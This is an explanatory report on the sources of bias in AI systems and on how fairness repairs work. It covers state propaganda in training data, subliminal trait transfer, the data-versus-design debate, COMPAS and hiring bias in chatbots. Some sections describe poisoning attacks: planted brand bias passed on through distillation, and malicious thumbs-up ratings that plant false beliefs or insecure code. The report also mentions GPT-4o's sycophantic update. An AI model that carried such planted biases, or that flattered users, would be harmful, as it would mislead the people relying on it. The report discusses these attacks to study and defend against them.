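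Propaganda also reaches models through training, perhaps without anyone planning it. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of a public training dataset. They found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, that shared long passages with news written or selected by the Chinese state. This was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%.

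The researchers trained the older model Llama 2 13B on 6,400 state-scripted articles. When asked about Chinese politics in Chinese, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news about similar events had a smaller effect, so the state's wording seems to matter as well as the language.

The behaviour of commercial models fits this explanation. Waight and colleagues report that when people compared Chinese and English answers to the same questions, without knowing the original language, they judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe a government more favourably in its own language when the press there was less free. Each result could have another cause, but together with the training experiment, these results are strong evidence that state media influence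 chatbots. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has been unintentional so far, and worry that governments will now pursue it deliberately.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Developers often train one model on another's answers, which can pass on a planted bias. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to promote an invented brand, as did models trained on its output. A developer could catch this bias by searching that output for the brand.

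A trait hidden in seemingly unrelated data would be harder to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a model to love cats and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes started to favour cats too, although the data never mentioned animals. In principle, a prejudice could pass between models in the same way, and a filter for offensive text would not detect it.

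Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, using a common method called LoRA that needs little computing power, but disappeared when they adjusted the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, the share of answers in which a model named wolves as its favourite animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with none. They worked mainly with two small open models, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably, uses LoRA. The traits in these experiments were harmless tastes, and nobody has yet tested whether prejudice against people would spread as easily.

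### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, in March 2016 and shut it down after 16 hours because it was posting offensive messages. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) attributes the messages to Tay's conversations with trolls and presents the case as data poisoning.

That may overstate how much Tay learned. Users could make it repeat their words on request, and repeating a slur requires no change to the model. Tay also wrote offensive replies that nobody had dictated. Those could have come from what it learned that day or from its original training data, and outsiders can't tell which without Microsoft's records. The incident clearly shows that a group of users can make a public chatbot misbehave, but it is weaker evidence that they can retrain one.

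### Malicious ratings

Developers now usually collect ratings first and train on them later. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on this process by a single user with an ordinary account. The user can't write the model's answers, but can prompt the model until it produces a false one and then give that answer a thumbs-up. The researchers mixed 200 malicious ratings into a set of 2,000 and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on all of them.

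| Aim of the attack | Chosen in multiple-choice questions (%) | Appears in open answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model believe in an invented animal | 65 (5 before the attack) | No clear effect |
| Spread false financial news | 81 (34 before the attack) | No clear effect |
| Make the model write insecure code | 53 | 60 |

The model's general ability barely changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. As with planted documents, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time.

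The attack was much weaker in open answers, which are closer to normal use. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, false claims appeared in only 16% of these answers. A different training method also reduced the original attack's effect on claims about the invented animal to about 11% in multiple-choice questions and 5% in open answers.

Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model could already write it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can strengthen an existing behavior more easily than they can teach a new fact. If so, ratings could also easily strengthen stereotypes learned in pretraining, but the researchers did not test for discrimination.

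These studies also did not test attacks on a deployed product, and none reports a commercial chatbot corrupted by malicious ratings. Companies may screen ratings, and OpenAI combines them with other rewards. But a successful attack would affect everyone who used the updated model, not just the attacker.

### Defences and their costs

Anthropic points out that defenders have an advantage, because attackers must plant their documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. One defence is to trace where text came from and leave out suspect sources. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions. They also removed Russian-language text on certain topics, arguing that Russian law suppresses every view except the state's. This filter may also remove what dissenting Russians wrote about those topics.

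A list of banned sites also misses copies of their text on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. Graf and colleagues suggest treating website comments separately from articles, or checking for text added since an earlier copy of the page. Discarding all comments would be simpler but would remove a lot of informal writing, probably including dialects that are rare in edited articles. The choice is hardest for small languages, because an attacker needs less text to dominate them and developers have less text to spare.

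Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims. A defence that stops the attack in the 250-document study could therefore still let biased claims into the training data.

A developer can limit how many ratings it counts from each user. If an attack needs 200 ratings and the developer counts at most five per account, the attacker needs 40 accounts. This is safer than relying on honest ratings to outweigh malicious ones. But people can open many accounts, and stopping them may require identity checks that honest users dislike. A limit also reduces the influence of the people who use the chatbot most and may know its faults best.

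Developers can also look for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously alike or unusual, but minority users' ratings may look unusual too. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 speak a dialect that it often misunderstands and 50 are attackers. If the developer discards the 1% of accounts whose ratings differ most from everyone else's, it could remove all 50 attackers and 950 of the dialect speakers. Judging by the remaining ratings, the chatbot would then appear to serve nearly everyone well. Having people read the flagged ratings before discarding them would reduce this risk, but it takes time and reviewers who understand the dialect.

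Finally, a developer can delay updates and test the new model against the old one before releasing it. That would have helped with a chatbot that learned directly from live conversations, and it gives the developer time to notice a sudden burst of similar ratings. However, it also delays corrections that honest users have asked for. The tests also have to cover the right problem. OpenAI's automated tests missed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update, and a toxicity test would have missed many of the stereotypes that Abbas and colleagues found.

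## How can one tell whether the data or the design is to blame?

In June 2020, someone gave PULSE, an image program from Duke University, a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced the face of a white man. PULSE generates a sharp, realistic face that would match the pixelated photograph if shrunk. Many faces fit the same few pixels, so the result depends on which faces the program has learned to generate.

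Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the data. He wrote that PULSE made everyone look white because its network had learned from mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African (Synced, 2020). Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that she was "sick of this framing". In tweets collected by The Gradient, she argued that harms can't be reduced to dataset bias and urged AI researchers to listen to people from marginalised groups who study these harms.

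LeCun answered that he had meant this particular system. He listed five possible causes of bias: the data, the features, and the model's architecture, objective and deployment. But he considered data the main source in modern systems, because they learn from raw inputs rather than hand-designed features. Critics replied that engineers still choose the objective. One of them, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, argued that a system trained on the whole American population to minimise average error would still make almost everyone look white.

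PULSE's developers also blamed unbalanced data. They retrained PULSE on more varied faces, but *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that the new version's accuracy on race was between 79% and 90%, so more diverse data did not remove every error.

Sara Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond “Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem”* that a model's design can contribute to harm and that some designs are better than others. Because real data are messy and developers can't foresee everything that will cause bias, they should consider how choices such as training length affect underrepresented groups. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises her doubts about fixing the data alone, which requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have complete, reliable labels for them. Her argument concerns responsibility and remedies, so it holds even if LeCun was right about PULSE.

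### Five tests

To separate the causes, a tester changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Test | Suspect the data if | Suspect the design if |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the data, change the training | The bias stays the same | The bias changes |
| Keep the training, change the data | The bias changes | The bias stays the same |
| Compare the model before and after post-training | The bias is there before, or the post-training examples contain it | The bias appears only afterwards, and the examples don't contain it |
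| Remove the system prompt | The bias remains, though training may also be responsible | The bias disappears |
| Compare outputs with similar training examples | Both are equally skewed | The outputs are more skewed |

The hospital study kept the same data but changed what the algorithm was trained to predict, and the Grok tests compared the model with and without its system prompt. In both cases, the results pointed to the design as the source of the bias.

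However, a positive result for one cause doesn't rule out the other. LeCun's Senegal example shows that different data would change the faces PULSE generates, but a different design might change them too.

### Swapping the post-training data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) investigated 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement that people also make. A model with a framing bias, for example, might prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

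The researchers took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example instructions and answers, one associated with each model. They trained each model on each set three times to allow for chance, then measured how much the resulting models' patterns of bias differed.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 |
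| Post-training data | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 |

When models were grouped by pretrained model, the distance within groups was 11% smaller than the distance between groups, compared with only 4% when they were grouped by post-training data. Pretraining therefore mattered more, although models with the same origin still differed considerably. The pattern was the same for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had post-trained.

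Tracing a bias to a stage of training does not show whether the data or the design caused it. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in the text they learned from. Pretraining one architecture on different texts would separate these causes, but Itzhak and colleagues considered that too expensive.

Their experiment also shows that comparing a model before and after post-training can mislead about where a bias comes from. On one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both pretrained models scored close to zero on a scale from −1 to 1. After their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. But when the researchers swapped the post-training data, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models still had positive ones. Post-training apparently brought out a difference already latent in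 the pretrained models.

### Political lean before and after post-training

The same problem complicates an early finding about chatbots' politics. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, and most scored left of centre. Five pretrained models scored near the centre, so post-training seemed to be the cause.

Pretrained models continue text rather than answer questions, though, and on average 42% of their responses were invalid. Their scores were mostly indistinguishable from the scores of random answers, which also land near the centre. Rozado therefore called this part of the study inconclusive. He also made GPT-3.5 lean left or right by training it further on about 7 million tokens of partisan text. This shows that post-training can create a political lean, but not that it created the one in commercial chatbots.

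Newer evidence suggests that the political lean starts earlier. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines OLMo 3, whose developers published its data and intermediate versions. The pretrained model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions on policy issues such as welfare and migration, though its answers were less consistent. The researchers also used language models to classify samples of the training documents.

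| Training data for OLMo 3 | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 1.77 |
| Late pretraining | 1.66 |
| Example answers for post-training | 6.28 |
| Preference pairs for post-training | 4.46 |

Only 2–3% of the post-training documents leaned either way, compared with 5–6% in pretraining, but those few were much more one-sided. So if post-training strengthens a lean, the cause may be its data rather than its method.

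Ceron and colleagues found that, across three families of models, the positions in the training data correlated with the models' own at 0.88 on average. This is weaker evidence of the data's influence than it seems, because the different pretraining datasets correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model's positions would also correlate with datasets it was not trained on. Ceron and colleagues caution that they have not shown causation.

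### The same opinions, taught in five ways

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the data and the method separately. They chose survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They then made eleven training sets, in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

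They trained three pretrained models in five ways, all of which began by having the model imitate example answers. Some then added direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Others added group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers and training favours those with the highest rewards, or combined both methods. The earlier stages used balanced examples, so only the last stage introduced a skew.

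If 70% of the examples favor Democrats and the model favors them 85% of the time, it has amplified the skew by 15 percentage points. The table averages the study's results over the three models and three pairs of groups.

| Training | Amplification on reworded training questions (points) | Amplification on new questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| Imitation, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
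| Imitation, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| Imitation, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| Imitation, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

The data determined which side the models took. With imitation alone, Llama's agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the examples. The training method affected how far the models exaggerated the skew. Reversing the order of DPO and GRPO changed the average from 4.4 to 12.9 points. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the majority in the examples, but less strongly than the examples did.

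The exact differences depend partly on the measure, which counts only a model's most likely answer. When Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the answers, the models still amplified the skew, but by less, especially after training by imitation alone.

The training method also affected whether better data could correct an existing lean. A second round of imitation with roughly balanced examples removed the lean, while DPO with balanced examples left most of it. A developer who saw only the DPO result might wrongly conclude that the original data had nothing to do with the lean.

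Bhatia, Nayak and Kamath (2025), in *Value Drifts*, found that different training algorithms produced different values from the same preference data. This is evidence that a model's values don't come from its data alone.

### Comparing pictures with their captions

If a model's output is more skewed than its training data, the design seems to be to blame, but only if the comparison is fair. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared images from Stable Diffusion with its public training data for 62 occupations. They generated 500 images per occupation with each of four short prompts, such as "A portrait photo of a mechanic".

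The generated images seemed to amplify the gender skew by 12.57 percentage points on average. But the training captions often mentioned gender, especially when it was unusual for the job. Gender appeared in 68% of captions for female mechanics, compared with 30% for male mechanics. The prompts never mentioned gender, so it is fairer to compare the generated images only with training images whose captions didn't mention it either.

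| Training images used for comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, the amplification fell to 0.68 points. This is a lower bound, because many captions specified a gender. With only the captions that didn't specify one, it was 2.05 points. Most of the apparent amplification therefore came from the mismatch between captions and prompts. This changes the diagnosis, but people who type short prompts still get the more skewed pictures.

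It also weakens one argument in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026), which cites amplification as evidence that cleaner data won't be enough. The paper also cites an experiment that is harder to explain away, in which models choosing among candidates developed biases towards invented groups even though the researchers had controlled the candidates' quality.

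Searching the training data can also miss a cause of bias that is there. Liu and colleagues had models with political, educational or religious leanings answer maths, general-knowledge and reasoning questions, then trained smaller models on those answers. The smaller models picked up the leanings, although their training data contained no questions that explicitly asked for opinions.

### What outsiders can find out

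Asking a chatbot where its bias comes from is not very informative. It has no reliable record of its own training, and post-training shapes all its answers, including those about itself. Marin-Llobet and colleagues note that models can express firm disapproval of biases that still affect their decisions, as GPT-4 did when it praised African Americans but associated their dialect with negative traits. When a chatbot repeats its system prompt, that is somewhat better evidence because the prompt is part of its input, but the chatbot can still misquote it.

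Better tests require the training data, copies of the model from each stage, the settings of the finished product and enough computing power to retrain the model. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that most researchers who study bias work outside the major AI companies and lack this access. They want companies to share copies from successive stages, keep old models available and disclose their data sources. For now, the most informative experiments use fairly small open models, and their results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

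Outsiders can still establish that a bias exists. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes a test by Rickman, who took 617 real care records, changed only the gendered words and asked language models to summarise them. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively but recast the same facts about women as emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference, which shows that the bias is avoidable. But the two models differ in both data and design, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them caused the bias.

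### Biases with more than one cause

Even full access won't always yield a single culprit. In the earlier screening example, a program misdiagnosed 40% of a minority that made up 5% of the records. Either of two changes would have reduced that error to 10%:

| Minority's error | Program minimises the ordinary average | Program counts both groups equally |
|---|---|---|
| Minority is 5% of the records | 40% | 10% |
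| Minority is 50% of the records | 10% | 10% |

The high error requires both a small minority in the data and an ordinary average in the design. A tester who changed only one of these would therefore be right to blame the one they changed.

LeCun's own remedy also makes it hard to separate data from design. He recommended showing a program every category equally often during training, and another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, replied that this was also an algorithmic choice. The remedy would probably be cheaper than collecting thousands of new records, but the developer would still need to know who belongs to the minority.

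## Which fairness measures repair which source of bias?

A developer can try to repair a biased model by changing the training data, the training objective, or the finished model's decisions. In each case, a fairness measure such as equal opportunity sets the standard for the repair. But a model can meet that standard and still be biased, because developers usually have to check it against the same records that caused the bias.

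### Repairs to data, training and decisions

Reweighting changes how much each record counts during training. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, illustrate the usual formula, which comes from Kamiran and Calders:

weight = (group's share of records × label's share of records) ÷ share of records with both

In their example, ten firefighters take a promotion exam. Five of the seven white candidates are promoted, but only one of the three Hispanic candidates is. The promoted Hispanic candidate gets a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 1.8, and each promoted white candidate gets 0.7 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 0.84. Among those not promoted, each Hispanic candidate gets 0.6 and each white candidate gets 1.4. With these weights, 60% of each group counts as promoted, so race on its own no longer predicts promotion.

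Constrained training leaves the records alone and changes the program's goal. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, describe two versions. The program can minimise its errors while keeping unfairness below a fixed limit, or it can minimise a sum:

errors + λ × unfairness

Unfairness here is the gap between groups on the chosen measure, and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to close it.

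Group thresholds change only the final decisions, by requiring a different score from each group. The bank in the first section accepted 80% of the applicants in group A who would repay but only 50% of those in group B. To equalise these rates, it could lend to 48 of the 80 people it refused in group B. All 80 have the same score, so it would have to pick at random, and about 10 of the 48 would repay and 38 would default. Alternatively, it could turn away about 19 of the people it accepted in group A, 15 of whom would have repaid. That would also satisfy equal opportunity, but no applicant would gain from it. Finer scores would make the repair cheaper, but thresholds can't supply information that the scores lack. However, a company can apply thresholds to a model it bought and can't retrain.

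Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared all three kinds of repair on artificial records generated with privacy protection, which can widen gaps between groups. Reweighting reliably narrowed the gaps but reduced accuracy, while constrained training preserved accuracy but narrowed the gaps less. Adjusting the decisions usually gave the best balance between accuracy and narrower gaps.

### Missing people and wrong labels

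In the earlier example, the best available rule accepts 900 of the 1,800 people in group B, but the program rejected the whole group after two thirds of its qualified people went missing from the record. A fairness constraint can correct this only if the best rule satisfies it on the damaged record, because otherwise the constraint excludes that rule.

| The best rule, measured on the record | Group A | Group B, qualified people missing | Group B, qualified people mislabelled |
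|---|---|---|---|
| Share of qualified people accepted | 67% | 67% (200 of 300) | 67% (200 of 300) |
| Share of unqualified people accepted | 33% | 33% (300 of 900) | 47% (700 of 1,500) |
| Share of everyone accepted | 50% | 42% (500 of 1,200) | 50% (900 of 1,800) |

When people are missing from the training data, the best rule meets equal opportunity and equalized odds but not demographic parity. When raters instead mislabel those same people as unqualified, the rule no longer meets equalized odds, because 400 qualified people it accepts are recorded as unqualified. It still meets equal opportunity, which covers only people recorded as qualified, as long as the distortion is random and those people are therefore a representative sample of everyone who is qualified.

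Calibration does not help here. Because qualified people are missing from the data, only 200 of the 500 recorded members of group B whom the best rule accepts are qualified. Giving them a score of 40% would pass the calibration test, although the real share who are qualified is 67%.

The constraint must also ensure that the biased rule produces more apparent errors than the best rule. Under equal opportunity, a program that rejects everyone in group B must reject everyone in group A too. When people are missing from the data, rejecting everyone produces 3,000 apparent errors, compared with 2,200 for the best rule. When people are mislabelled, it produces 3,000, compared with 2,600. The program therefore chooses the best rule in both cases.

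Blum and Stangl proved when this works in general. Let r be group B's share of the population and e the best rule's error rate. Let q and u be the shares of B's qualified and unqualified people who stay on the record, and m the share of those remaining qualified people whom raters mislabel. Two conditions must hold:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e)(1 − 2m)q − eu] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × [(1 − e)u − e(1 − 2m)q] > 0

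If the first condition fails, the program rejects everyone in both groups, and if the second fails, it accepts everyone. Both conditions hold if group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than one person in three, no matter how bad the distortion is.

The repair can fail when group B is larger. Suppose both groups have 1,800 members and raters mislabel two thirds of B's qualified people. The best rule now appears to make 1,400 errors, while rejecting everyone appears to make only 1,200, so the constrained program rejects all 3,600 people.

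Blum and Stangl's results for three repairs are as follows:

| Does it restore the best rule? | Qualified people missing | Qualified people mislabelled | Both, or with unqualified people missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | If the conditions hold | If the conditions hold | If the conditions hold |
| Equalized odds | If the conditions hold | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

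This version of reweighting makes group B's share of qualified people match group A's. If two thirds of the qualified people are missing, the developer counts each remaining one three times, which restores the original 600 qualified to 300 unqualified among those the best rule accepts. If they are mislabelled instead, each person still labelled qualified must count five times. Those labelled qualified then outweigh those labelled unqualified by 1,000 to 700 among the people the rule accepts, and are outweighed by 800 to 500 among those it rejects, which is enough for the program to choose correctly.

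Reweighting can fail when two distortions cancel out in the totals. Suppose group B has 1,200 people, 300 of them qualified, and the available information perfectly identifies who is qualified. Raters mislabel 150 of the qualified people as unqualified, and 600 of the 900 unqualified people never enter the record. The record then holds 600 people, of whom 150, or 25%, are labelled qualified. That matches the true share, so reweighting changes nothing. Yet the best rule, which accepts exactly the qualified people, now appears to make 150 errors, the same number as rejecting everyone. If raters mislabelled 15 more qualified people, the program would reject the whole group even after reweighting. Requiring equal opportunity would still restore the best rule.

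### How far the proof reaches

All these results depend on the assumption that the two groups are equally qualified. If the record of 300 qualified people among 1,200 in group B were accurate, rejecting all 1,200 would produce 300 real errors, and the constraint would raise that number to 400. Some people would accept the 100 extra errors to give qualified members of the group a chance, but they could no longer defend the constraint as a way to improve accuracy.

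The proof also assumes unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated the case where qualified people are missing from the training data, using equalized odds as the constraint. In theory, the repaired model should match the best rule's decision for everyone. Averaged over different amounts of distortion, it did so for about 84% of people after training on 300 examples, 94% after 3,000 and 98% after 30,000. With 3,000 examples and no more than a fifth of the minority's qualified people missing, an unconstrained model did better. Their model had only seven adjustable numbers, and more complex ones would probably need more data.

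Unequal acceptance rates reduced the repaired model's accuracy more than scarce data did. When the best rule accepted 50% of the minority and 80% of the majority, the repaired model made the same decision as that rule for only 42% of the minority, even with 30,000 examples. Randomly deleting 99% of the minority examples, whether or not the people were qualified, reduced agreement for that group to 69%.

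Sharma and Deshpande (2024) showed in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also showed that the repair still works if the best rule's error rate varies from person to person, as long as it stays below some maximum. The repair can also work for any pattern of data if the model may decline to decide unclear cases, such as people with between a 30% and a 70% chance of being qualified, and leave them to someone else. The proof still relies on the most doubtful assumption, that the best rule treats the groups equally on undistorted data.

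Sharma and Deshpande are also more favourable to demographic parity, which Blum and Stangl had dismissed as inadequate. If nobody is missing from the record, their conditions for demographic parity reduce to those for equal opportunity. This fits the worked example, where the best rule accepts 50% of both groups when people are only mislabelled. According to their formula, demographic parity can repair the bias even when qualified people are missing. But the best rule then does not satisfy demographic parity on the record, so the formula can hold only if the developer measures acceptance rates among real applicants instead, which is feasible because demographic parity needs no labels.

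### Why a wrong target passes the tests

A fairness constraint that uses labels can't reveal that the label measures the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients from each of two groups, and 200 in each group are seriously ill. All 200 in group A have high medical costs, but only 100 in group B do, because the other 100 rarely see a doctor. A model that predicts high costs perfectly selects all 200 seriously ill patients in group A but only 100 of the 200 in group B.

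| Share of patients selected | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Of those with high costs | 100% | 100% |
| Of those with low costs | 0% | 0% |
| Of those who are seriously ill | 100% | 50% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration when measured against costs, so enforcing any of these constraints would correct nothing. Akpinar and colleagues warn that enforcing equalized odds on costs can create an illusion of fairness.

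The missing 100 patients are in a sense mislabelled, but not at random. The label misses ill people who rarely see a doctor, and the model can recognise them from their thin medical records. The remaining "high-cost" patients are therefore not a fair sample of the ill, and Blum and Stangl's repair relied on having a fair sample.

Demographic parity ignores labels, so it would reveal the gap between 20% and 10%. But the same gap would appear if group B were healthier, and equalizing the rates wouldn't show the hospital which members of group B are ill. The hospital needs a better target, such as the measures of illness that Obermeyer and colleagues used.

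### COMPAS and the conflict between measures

Even with the right label, a developer often has to choose between fairness measures. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

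Both claims can be true at once. In an invented example with two groups of 1,000 defendants, the tool flags 60% of those in each group who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged, and will reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Flagged, but will not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
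| Will not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| Share of those who will not reoffend whom the tool flags | 40% | 27% |

The general formula is:

false alarm rate = b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c

For a tool with two scores, calibration requires that the same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and equal opportunity requires that the tool flag the same share of reoffenders in both groups. If the groups have different base rates (the share of all members who reoffend), their false alarm rates must then differ too, and equalized odds fails. The exceptions are a tool that never raises a false alarm and one that never flags anybody. Chouldechova proved this kind of conflict in 2017, as Narla (2026) notes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, and the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues covers scores with many levels.

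The choice between measures depends on which mistake matters more. A judge who relies on a score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who would not have reoffended cares more about being wrongly rated high-risk. The COMPAS records count rearrests, not crimes, so unequal policing may explain part of the difference in base rates. Calibration and error rates can't show how much, since both are calculated using rearrest as the measure of reoffending.

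### Group thresholds in eight tests

Narla applied one method of setting group thresholds to models in eight tests, two of which used the same data, ranging from criminal justice to school performance. When the goal was demographic parity, the result depended heavily on the initial gap in acceptance rates between the best- and worst-treated groups. Thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was less than 5 points.

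The second result is less serious than it sounds, because all four cases came from two lending datasets and the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Four of the five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups, such as the seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. Ignoring groups with fewer than 30 people turned all four into improvements. In the fifth, Narla had chosen the thresholds on records that the model had almost memorised, and choosing them on fresh records reversed the result.

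A repair can also score well on a fairness measure and still leave the predictions inaccurate. In data from the online lender Lending Club, one model predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest quarter. Thresholds brought the ratio close to 1, but only because the model then predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in each of the four groups, up from less than 4%. The real default rate was 20%. The ratio alone does not show this increase. The fairness constraint may not explain all of it, because Narla's method also changed the balance between kinds of error.

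The loss of accuracy also varied. On law school records, thresholds cut the gap between racial groups by 96–97% for three models. One model lost one percentage point of accuracy, and the other two lost about 15 and 16. These tests show whether thresholds close a gap, but not whether they correct a bias, because nobody knows how distorted the original records were.

### Instructions and internal edits in language models

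An employer who uses a chatbot to screen résumés can tell it not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared such instructions with changing how the model represents race and sex internally. They used real résumés with swapped names and tried four instructions, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of principles.

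In a simple test, the instructions kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points for four open models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as Meta's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Any gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference.

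The gap disappeared when the commercial models reasoned before answering, but returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Changing the candidate's race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision for 63 résumés, but its explanations never mentioned either.

The internal edit relies on the fact that a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black and white people, and the difference between the two averages gave them a "race direction". They found a "sex direction" in the same way. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along each direction:

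new activation = old activation − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

This edit usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. It resembles deleting the column for race, but it also reduces the effect of some proxies for race. The researchers had found the race direction using explicit signals of race, yet the edit also reduced bias when the only clue to race was a college, such as historically Black Morehouse.

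The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. It requires access to the model's internals, so an employer who rents a commercial chatbot can't apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two races and two sexes, left out detailed job descriptions, and used models that are no longer current.

Later work on a different task supports their doubts about instructions. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports that a debiasing instruction produced no statistically significant improvement on any type of bias when models invented user profiles. However, Gao and colleagues found no significant gap by race or sex in GPT-5.4-mini, a model from March 2026, without any such instruction. Training may therefore remove the gap, but the prompts in that study left out the details that brought it back for Karvonen and Marks, a description of company culture and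 a limit on how many candidates could pass.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that removing a concept from a model's internals does not guarantee fairness, because a trait can be entangled with information the task needs and an incomplete removal can give false reassurance. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), researchers changed models' hiring rates by strengthening or weakening an internal direction for "expertise". They also found that behavioural tests often understate the distinctions a model makes internally. A model might therefore still judge expertise unfairly after its internal direction for race has been removed.

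The direction of the bias isn't fixed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that six open models gave women lower scores when job advertisements used assertive, stereotypically masculine language. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates. The main cause was an explicit statement of the candidate's group, so hiding it should help. A fixed penalty or bonus for each group would be a poor repair because the right correction depends on the advertisement's wording.

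Post-training could be a better place to intervene. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models with post-training chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. In ten models compared before and after post-training, it increased the advantages for women and Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the disadvantage for disabled candidates.

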